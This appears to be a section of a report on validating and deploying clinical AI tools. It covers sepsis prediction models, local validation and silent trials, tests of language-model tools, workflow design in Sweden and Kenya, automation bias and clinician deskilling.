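Researchers usually report a tool's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well it ranks patients. For a sepsis tool, this is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

The mix of patients affects this figure. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the first Epic model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Results can also differ within one health system. Dutta and colleagues found that the second version had an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Most intensive care patients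 already have abnormal readings, so those developing sepsis are harder to pick out.

Local clinical habits also affect how well a model works. The first model used antibiotics as an input, so its scores depended partly on how early local doctors prescribed them. The second can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that this affected 10% of sepsis patients at Emory Healthcare in Georgia and 30% at the University of Michigan.

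Equipment and coding can also shift a model's results. A new laboratory test may change the numbers the model receives, as the new troponin test did at St. Michael's. Two hospitals may give the same illness different billing codes, so a model trained on one hospital's codes partly learns that hospital's billing practice.

Some tools work well outside the health system that developed them, but another system can only find this out by testing them. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke's sepsis model at four community sites run by another health system and found an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960.

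### Disease frequency and false alarms

As with the deterioration score described earlier, alerts are less often correct where the condition is rarer. The formula for positive predictive value (PPV) gives the size of the effect:

PPV = (sensitivity × frequency) ÷ [(sensitivity × frequency) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − frequency)]

The part before the division sign is the share of all patients who get a correct alert. The part after it adds the share who get a false one. Suppose a hospital with 10,000 admissions uses a sepsis tool that has a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%.

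| | Sepsis in 7% of admissions | Sepsis in 2% of admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 700 | 200 |
| Correct alerts (33% of them) | 231 | 66 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,300 | 9,800 |
| False alerts (17% of them) | 1,581 | 1,666 |
| Alerts that are correct | 12.7%, about one in 8 | 3.8%, about one in 26 |

The tool would need a specificity of about 95% for one in eight alerts to be correct at the lower frequency. A hospital where sepsis is rare should therefore look especially closely at specificity when it compares products.

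### The first Epic sepsis model

The 33% and 83% figures come from a study of the first Epic model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). The researchers looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

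The AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18% of the total) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It did flag 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, but staff would have had to assess an average of 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

Epic disputed the findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company as saying that the researchers chose a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and skipped the tuning a hospital should do before launch. Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients in real use.

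The point about tuning is fair, and the 183 patients are a potential benefit. But the threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes that are too imprecise to be useful to clinicians.

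University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports on a later evaluation of 77,000 hospitalised adults. The model looked accurate when researchers counted scores from after a patient had received tests or treatment for sepsis, but by then a doctor already suspected it. Dutta and colleagues report that the AUROC in this evaluation fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than chance, when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment.

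*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the sepsis model and found an average AUROC of 0.65. The results varied so much between sites that this average is a poor predictor of how the model will perform at any one hospital. Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the review mostly covered first-generation models, and that Epic also advises customers to validate and adapt its tools locally.

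### The second version

Epic's second sepsis model uses a different statistical method, and a health system can retrain it on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, after each system had retrained the model. To compare the systems, they found the threshold for each one at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

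| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new model did better than the old one at every site. But the right threshold differed so much between sites that hospitals can't safely copy one another's. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

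The last row makes the results look worse. The study left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model had no reliable score for them. At Michigan, 60% of the remaining cases is only about 42% of all cases.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a different problem. They studied 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, where the second version was running silently without local retraining. When they judged each stay by its highest score, as most studies do, the AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each correct one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each correct one.

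The hour-by-hour figures are closer to what a nurse experiences. If a patient gets an alert on Monday and develops sepsis on Friday, the alert can count as a success when the whole stay is scored, but it didn't help staff decide what to do on Monday. Wong and colleagues also analysed individual predictions and found better results, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours. Their sites had retrained the model and they used a different method, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the difference.

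The two studies also differ on silencing repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend it because it reduces the number of alerts. In the Tufts data, silencing further alerts for eight hours after each alert lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms blocked later, useful warnings. A hospital should therefore test the silencing rule along with the model.

None of these studies shows that the second version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting better outcomes with an Epic sepsis model. It was a before-and-after study of the first version, and it used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis.

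### Local validation step by step

Mass General Brigham, a health system with nine acute hospitals, ran the second version silently from March to August 2024 before deciding whether to use it. Dutta and colleagues' analysis covers 198,494 hospital visits and illustrates most of the steps below.

1. Fix the intended use. The hospital writes down which patients the tool covers, who gets the alert and what that person does next. "Warn the emergency nurse about adults who aren't yet on antibiotics" is specific enough to test, but "detect sepsis" isn't.

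2. Choose past cases. These should include every eligible patient from a recent period and none whose records trained the model. It helps to check how many easy cases there are. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and very few of those patients had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

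3. Define the true outcome. The analysts compared three standard definitions of sepsis. One counted 5,832 cases and another only 2,366 in the same visits. They also read 35 patient records to check that their database queries were correct. A bad definition can build in unfairness, as it did in the tool that mistook cost for illness.

4. Measure discrimination, meaning how well the tool ranks patients, and leave out scores from after clinicians had begun to suspect the condition. For the definition on which the model was trained, leaving out scores from after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics made no difference. But when the analysts kept only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell to 0.75.

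5. Check calibration, meaning whether predicted risks match what happens. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should develop sepsis. When the analysts treated the scores as probabilities, the average gap was about five percentage points, which is large when only 2.9% of visits involve sepsis. Calibration matters most if clinicians will see the score itself, because they may take a 60 to mean a 60% risk.

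6. Compare groups of patients. At Tufts, the model falsely flagged about a third of patients over 69 who didn't have sepsis, compared with fewer than 1% of those under 34. But it caught only 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group and 67% in the older one. The hospital then has to decide which differences it can accept, since no tool can satisfy every measure of fairness.

7. Set the alert threshold, and convert it into work. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of visits. That is about 250 flagged visits a day across the nine hospitals, or 28 per hospital. Nurses can say whether they could manage 28, but few could judge a false-positive rate of 19%.

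8. Run a silent trial with the chosen threshold.

9. Decide. The team should set its limits before it sees the results, because it is easy to accept a disappointing figure after months of work. It might go ahead, limit the tool to one department, retrain and retest it, or reject it.

### What a silent trial adds

Testing on past records can't show whether the tool will get its data in time. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) point out in *STEP* that a hospital also has to find eligible patients as they arrive, run the model reliably and return the result while it is still useful.

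Live data are often less complete than stored records. *Development of a machine learning model* describes a British model that predicts how many surgical patients will need intensive care beds. The version that used data from preoperative assessments lost more accuracy on live data than a simpler version did. Staff had apparently entered some of the assessment data later, so it was in the stored records but not in the live data.

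A silent trial can also reveal that a model has stopped working. *The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the proportion of left and right kidneys affected, and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

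Connections to patient data may also fail. *P-WIN deployment* describes a 90-day silent trial of a warning tool in a children's intensive care unit, during which some data requests failed intermittently. Only about one alert in 25 was correct, though the tool did better than the unit's existing one.

A trial should therefore record more than accuracy. Campanella and colleagues suggest measuring the share of eligible cases the system finds, how often the model runs successfully, and how long results take. Their software, STEP, looks for new pathology cases on a schedule, sends each slide to the model once, retries failed runs on request and logs what happened. Three institutions have used it to test a model that predicts a lung cancer mutation. This shows that hospitals can share the software for silent trials, though each still has to build its own connections to local systems.

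If a hospital already relies on an older tool, a silent trial of its replacement may not be practical. The four sites in Wong and colleagues' study instead switched alerts to the second Epic model and kept the first running silently, so they could still compare the two on the same patients.

Silent trials vary widely in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the tool's output against what was actually wrong with patients. No formal guidelines existed for running silent trials, which Tikhomirov calls concerning in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). A committee that hears a tool has passed a silent trial should ask how the team knew which outputs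 were correct.

Even a good silent trial can't show how clinicians will respond to the alerts or whether patients benefit, because nobody acts on the output.

### Testing tools based on language models

A risk score is a single number that analysts can compare with what happened to the patient. A language model may produce a paragraph that gives the correct diagnosis but includes an unnecessary test and omits an allergy, so clinicians have to judge it.

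Suppose a hospital wants a tool that reads an emergency doctor's notes and suggests diagnoses the doctor may have overlooked. The hospital could collect 300 of its past cases, including common complaints, rare emergencies, and notes that are short or contradictory. Two doctors would write down what a safe answer must include for each case before the tool is run. These lists would make omissions easier to spot, because a fluent answer can seem complete when it isn't.

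Two other clinicians would then grade each answer separately, recording the number of errors and how serious each one is, and a third would settle disagreements. If the team mixes in answers written by doctors and hides the source of every answer, it can also compare the tool with ordinary practice.

| Severity | Example | Limit in 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Severe: could cause death or lasting harm | Leaves out meningitis when the notes describe its signs | None |
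| Moderate: could delay care or lead to an unnecessary procedure | Recommends a scan the patient had yesterday | 6 |
| Minor: wrong but unlikely to affect care | Gets the length of a cough wrong by a day | 30 |

These limits are invented, and the hospital would have to choose its own. Averaging all errors into one score would be a mistake because many perfect answers about coughs could hide a missed case of meningitis.

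Three hundred cases can't rule out rare errors. If the graders find no severe errors, the true rate is probably below 1%, but in a department that sees 20,000 patients a year, that could still mean up to 200 severe errors. The team can add more cases of the most dangerous conditions, but it also needs to keep checking answers after launch. It can reuse the case set whenever the developer changes the model or its instructions.

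Language-model tools can go through silent trials too. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a tool that searches cancer patients' notes for six side effects of immunotherapy, including inflammation of the heart and lungs. From May to July 2025, it processed 884 notes in near-real time without affecting care. It assessed how severe each side effect was, whether the treatment had caused it, and how certain this was.

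The tool did less well than it had on past notes, which the researchers attributed to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of patients. It matched human reviewers on cause in 87% of notes but on severity in only 62%. Calling a mild rash moderate counts as a mismatch, and so does missing inflammation of the heart, which could kill a patient. A hospital would need to see the mismatches sorted by likely harm before it relied on the tool.

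*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) goes further and argues for judging generative AI by its usefulness in real settings rather than by benchmark scores. It uses the Epic sepsis model as an example and suggests breaking results down by ward, site and workflow and following them over time. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* comes closer to this standard than a case set can, because its raters looked for errors in real visits with and without the tool. But such a study needs many visits and raters, so a hospital should first use a case set to reject clearly unsafe tools.

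### How few cases a small hospital has

Dutta and colleagues' study included two critical access hospitals, an American category for small rural hospitals. Together they had 11,215 visits in five and a half months, and 102 of those involved sepsis under the most inclusive of the three definitions. Each hospital had an average of about nine cases a month.

A three-month silent trial at one of these hospitals would include about 28 cases. If the tool caught 17 of them, or 61%, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 42% to 76%. The hospital would need roughly 370 cases to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points, which would take more than three years. Under the strictest definition, the two hospitals had only 19 cases between them.

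Comparisons between patient groups are even harder. The children's intensive care trial had too few emergencies in some groups to test properly for fairness, and a rural hospital might see one or two sepsis cases a year in a small ethnic group.

A small hospital can still estimate its false alarms by combining how often the disease occurs among its own patients with the tool's results at similar hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 0.9% of visits to the two rural hospitals. With the 60% sensitivity and 94% specificity that the second model had at Emory, its positive predictive value there would be about 8%, or one correct alert in 12, compared with about one in four at Emory. This estimate assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, so the hospital should check it against the number of alerts in a silent trial.

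### Who should do the testing

McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* that each hospital should test the tools it uses, and Wong and colleagues recommend this for the second Epic model. The spread of thresholds from 14 to 37 is strong evidence for local testing.

Published research can't replace local tests yet. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, reviewed 275 publications and found that few tools had been tested on new patients or in other institutions. Only 20 publications reported an explicit analysis of equity or patient groups.

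But if every hospital had to validate every tool in full, small hospitals would have to either refuse useful tools or produce figures that mean very little, and hospitals would repeat much of each other's work. The shared laboratories that the Coalition for Health AI proposed are attractive because they could reduce both problems.

The first Epic model is a good argument for such laboratories. Its weakness affected more than one hospital, so a laboratory with records from several health systems would probably have found it before launch. Instead, the Michigan study came out three years after the model's release, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. A laboratory could also test competing products on the same patients, which few hospitals can afford.

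However, a laboratory couldn't have told Michigan to use a threshold of 14, or warned that 30% of its sepsis patients would have no reliable score in time. Those results depended on Michigan's patients and on how quickly its staff ran blood tests. A laboratory certificate might also make hospitals less careful about local testing.

Another proposal is to monitor tools continuously instead of relying on a test before launch. A single test goes out of date, although Dutta and colleagues found no drift over five and a half months. Depending on monitoring alone would be risky, because *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

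Starting to measure only after launch can also mislead the hospital, because alerts change what clinicians do. If an alert leads a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, a definition of sepsis based on those orders may count the patient as a case, making the tool look more accurate than it is. A tool that predicts cardiac arrest can look less accurate than it is, because the team may respond to a correct alert and prevent the arrest, which makes the alert look false. A silent trial avoids both problems, so the hospital should keep its results as a baseline for later monitoring.

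It would probably be best for laboratories or large health systems to measure general accuracy and compare products, and for groups of similar hospitals to pool their cases to set thresholds and compare results across patient groups. The 95 organisations using the second Epic model had nearly eight hospitals each on average, so many of them could already pool cases internally.

Each hospital would still run its own silent trial, even if the trial were too small to measure sensitivity. One of the rural hospitals, with about 33 visits a day, would have more than 200 in a week. If the tool received no data for a fifth of those patients, a count would reveal the fault within days, even if none of them had sepsis.

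## Fitting the tool into clinical work

An accurate output helps a patient only if someone sees it in time, can act on it and is free to do so. Small delays can add up and use up the warning time a tool provides. Suppose a sepsis score updates every hour, a nurse checks the list every 30 minutes, reaching a doctor takes 15 minutes and giving the antibiotic takes another 45. In the worst case, the patient waits two and a half hours after the first worrying reading. Updating the score every five minutes would shorten that wait by up to 55 minutes, even if the model were no more accurate.

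Staff also need time to respond. At the threshold Mass General Brigham examined, the tool would have flagged about 28 visits a day at each hospital. If a nurse needs ten minutes to assess each one, that is nearly five hours of work a day.

### Mapping the workflow

A workflow map sets out what happens between the tool's output and the patient's treatment. The project team should draw it by watching a few shifts, including nights, because written procedures often differ from what people do. For the invented hospital that wants a night-time alert for collapsed lungs, the map might look like this:

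| Question | Plan | What the team sees on a night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the alert? | The emergency doctor in charge | Doctors change over at midnight, but the alert still goes to the first doctor's phone |
| Where does it appear? | On the phone and beside the X-ray | The shared workstation shows only the original image |
| When does it arrive? | Within three minutes of the X-ray | This is soon enough, because patients wait at least 20 minutes for their results |
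| What happens next? | The doctor looks again and phones the on-call radiologist | The radiologist needs ten minutes to log in from home |
| What if nobody responds? | After ten minutes, the alert goes to the senior nurse | The nurse can keep the patient in the department but can't interpret the X-ray |
| What work stops? | Doctors no longer keep a paper list of X-rays for urgent review in the morning | The morning radiologist relies on that list for other problems too |

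The team can fix the first two problems before launch by linking the alert to the rota and changing the workstation's display. The paper list is harder to fix because dropping it could cause someone to miss a broken rib.

It is easy to forget to ask what work will stop. If nothing stops, staff must take the time for the new task from something else, and they may start skipping whichever task seems less useful. Three well-known tools deal with this in different ways:

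| | Sepsis Watch, United States | Mammography trial, Sweden | AI Consult, Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the output | A rapid response nurse | The radiologists reading the scan | The clinician seeing the patient |
| When | While the patient is in the emergency department | Before a radiologist reads the scan | While the clinician writes the notes |
| What happens next | The nurse checks the record and phones the doctor | One or two radiologists read the scan | The clinician changes the plan or keeps it |
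| Work removed | Little, though doctors get fewer direct alerts | The second reading of most scans | None |

### Sepsis Watch and the nurses who make the calls

Duke University Hospital launched Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. Staff had dismissed most of the alerts from an earlier warning system, so the project team decided not to send Sepsis Watch alerts straight to busy doctors. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the design.

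A nurse from the rapid response team, which normally helps patients who deteriorate on the wards, watches a list of emergency patients and their sepsis risk. When a patient's risk is high, the nurse reads the record and phones the emergency doctor. If the doctor agrees that the patient probably has sepsis, the nurse follows the case and checks that treatment happens on time.

This arrangement filters out some false alarms before they reach a doctor, and a phone call is harder to ignore than a pop-up. But the arrangement depends on skills the software doesn't supply. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) examines how the nurses did this work. Doctors weren't used to hearing about a possible diagnosis from a nurse who had not seen the patient. The nurses learned to look up what the doctor was likely to ask, and to choose carefully when to call and how to word the message. A hospital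 that installed the same model without nurses in this role would be using a different and untested system.

The staffing is also expensive if a hospital has no such team. Covering one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time nurses once holidays and sickness are included. Duke avoided some of this cost by giving the work to nurses it already employed, but they had other patients to look after.

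Both accounts examine how staff introduced and used the tool, so neither shows whether it saved lives. The good results described earlier for Duke's model at four community sites reflect how well it ranks patients, not how well the phone calls work.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial used AI to decide which scans needed both. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, scans the software rated as low or intermediate risk went to one radiologist, and high-risk scans went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

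According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of scans went to a single reader. Radiologists would therefore do about 110 readings for every 100 scans instead of 200, a cut of 45%. This is close to the 44% reduction in reading work in the trial's interim results, which covered the first 80,033 women. The 44% figure therefore seems to be based on the number of readings, and the saving in hours could be smaller if the remaining readings took longer.

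*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. The table's detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates of cancer diagnosed between screenings.

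| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity of screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity of screening | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancers found between screenings matter because they include those that the radiologists missed. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rates correspond to about 82 women with AI and 93 without, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a fifth. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that AI-supported screening was not worse than the usual method by more than a set margin.

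Sensitivity rose mostly because screening found more cancers. Even if the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would have risen to about 78%. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to ever harm the patient. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, this is less likely because most were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

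The design fits radiologists' work unusually well. They read scans as before, no alert interrupts them, and the AI removes second readings that the programme was already paying for. Countries that use one reader per scan cannot make this saving. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in that setting, where the benefit was higher cancer detection, which rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women with AI support.

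Clinicians elsewhere have also found some imaging tools easy to fit into their work. For *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 19 people, nearly all of them health professionals in cancer care. The interviewees reported little disruption from some screening tools and from software that outlines organs before radiotherapy, but expected more disruption from AI for 3D screening.

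### AI comments during consultations in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends what the officer has typed to a language model, which checks it for mistakes.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that much of the design concerned timing. In an early version, officers had to click a button to ask for advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and felt awkward about taking it back. The final version runs whenever the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription.

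The response is a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up. The tick means no concerns, and without it officers kept waiting in case a warning was coming. The officer can open or ignore the bell, but must acknowledge the pop-up before continuing. Penda also chose a fast model over ones that reason for longer, because late advice would be of little use.

Michigan Public (2026) reports a case in which the tool helped at the right time. Njeri, a clinical officer, listened to a baby's heart and heard a whoosh that can indicate a defect present from birth. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Njeri credits the tool and thinks she would have sent the child home without it.

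#### The 2025 study and the active rollout

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to 57 randomly chosen officers and compared them with 49 who didn't have it. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits in 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

In the first month, officers had training but little further encouragement, and they left serious (red) warnings unresolved about as often as the group that couldn't see the warnings. Penda then began an active rollout. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, managers discussed real cases in which a warning had helped, and each officer saw how their response to red warnings compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group.

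| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction during the active rollout |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Investigations | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

The improvement in diagnosis and treatment suggests that coaching matters, but the study can't isolate its effect because Penda also rewrote the model's instructions and fixed a fault that had made the tool slow during the first month. The margins of error for the two periods overlap, and the reduction in investigation errors was slightly smaller in the second period.

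A poor launch can endanger patients. During the tool's first month, a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. Red warnings weren't reliably visible at that time, and nobody could establish whether the officer saw them.

The study has other weaknesses. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for it and helped analyse the results. The doctors judged written records, so a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than it improves care. Patients were about equally likely to say they still felt unwell (3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without), but about 60% gave no answer.

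The typical visit also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so if all of the difference were extra work, it would take about 57 hours of clinicians' time each day.

#### The randomised trial that followed

A larger study of patients' health began four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 of their patients. They measured treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

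Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, presumably because some clinics had very different numbers of patients in the two groups. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one, which Agweyu and colleagues estimate at about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients.

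Officers with the tool wrote better notes, and experts more often approved of their diagnoses and treatment plans. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, which makes the earlier finding about longer visits less worrying. The model cost about four cents per patient. That figure excludes the cost of building and supporting the tool, but it is less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics.

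The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it may have missed some of the effect of an active rollout. Some officers in the comparison group may also have learned from AI Consult during the earlier study. Either could have hidden a benefit. On current evidence, the tool improves visit records and probably some decisions, but nobody has shown that it makes patients healthier.

### What studies of imaging AI leave out

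Penda's account of how it introduced its tool is unusually detailed. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies of AI in real clinical settings and found that only three described a deployment strategy. In one of the three, which involved 52 doctors who perform colonoscopies, the researchers concluded that their minimal approach had not been enough.

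Most of the studies measured speed or accuracy. Only 11 surveyed clinicians for their opinions, and only 13 discussed patient outcomes. Of the 31 that reported on efficiency, 22 found that AI improved it, seven found no change and two found that AI reduced it.

These results are probably too favourable. Wenderott and colleagues rated 32 of the 37 non-randomised studies as having a serious or critical risk of bias, and nearly half of all the studies reported a potentially relevant conflict of interest. Hospitals whose tools failed may also be less likely to publish. The review is more useful as a list of what can go wrong, including distracting alarms, unreliable results and too much trust in the tool.

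Some obstacles were basic. One hospital still used paper records and had a slow internet connection. *Sociotechnical influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2025) cites similar trouble in Thai clinics that used AI to look for diabetic eye disease. Poor connections and unsuitable lighting caused delays, and some nurses went back to their old routine.

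### Training and automation bias

Training often covers which buttons to press, but staff also need to know when the tool is likely to be wrong. For the collapsed-lung alert, a half-hour session could show doctors five cases the software missed and five false alarms. It could also explain which patients the software doesn't cover and how the screen looks when the software is offline. New and temporary staff need the same session, since they often work at night.

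One training session at launch is unlikely to be enough. *The AI pilot era is over for health systems*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes how Parkview Health, in Indiana, trained staff department by department before it switched on 18 generative AI features. Its informatics team cut back on routine support to help with the launch. Even so, only about a third of clinicians became heavy users, another third used the tools occasionally, and the rest largely ignored them. Parkview now plans more teaching, perhaps including one-to-one sessions.

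Heavy use of an AI tool isn't always a success, because clinicians may accept its output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

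The experiment included more wrong suggestions than a good tool would make, so its figures don't predict how often radiologists would make mistakes in practice. But the bias could be worse with a tool that is wrong less often, because radiologists may stop expecting errors.

Explaining an AI tool's output may not do much to prevent misplaced trust, though it is a popular remedy. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Nursing leaders urge caution as AI spreads in care*, Marc Benoy of Summa Health, in Ohio, argues that nurses trust a system too readily when they don't understand how it reaches its conclusions. But *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) found little benefit from explanations when it tested 457 American clinicians on written cases. Without AI, their diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Accuracy fell to about 62%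 with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and was only about 64% when the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used.

The order of work may matter more. If a radiologist records an opinion before seeing the AI's, the two can disagree. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Any scan that the software scored above a set level went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the radiologists' opinions independent of the AI's but, unlike the MASAI design, doesn't reduce their reading work.

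### Whether clinicians lose their skills

Automation bias affects decisions made with the tool, while loss of skill, or deskilling, shows up when the tool is unavailable, for example during a cyberattack or after a clinician moves to a hospital without it. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of colonoscopies in Poland.

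Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopy. Researchers compared only colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

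The fall may be real but have another cause. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients in the second period may have differed. The centres were also busier, doing 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period (including those with AI) compared with 795 in the first, and tired or hurried doctors may find fewer growths. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier, which loss of skill alone doesn't easily explain. The study is a good reason to check for deskilling elsewhere, but it doesn't establish how common or lasting the problem is.

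AI Consult may have had the opposite effect. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, and hardly changed among the others. The officers with the tool may have become better clinicians, or may only have learned to write notes that triggered fewer warnings. Timing could still matter, because AI Consult comments after the officer has made a decision, while the colonoscopy software points to the polyp before the doctor has had much chance to find it.

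Trainees face a separate risk, because they may never learn a skill that the tool always performs for them. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) warns that they could miss the difficult cases that teach doctors to make decisions independently. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

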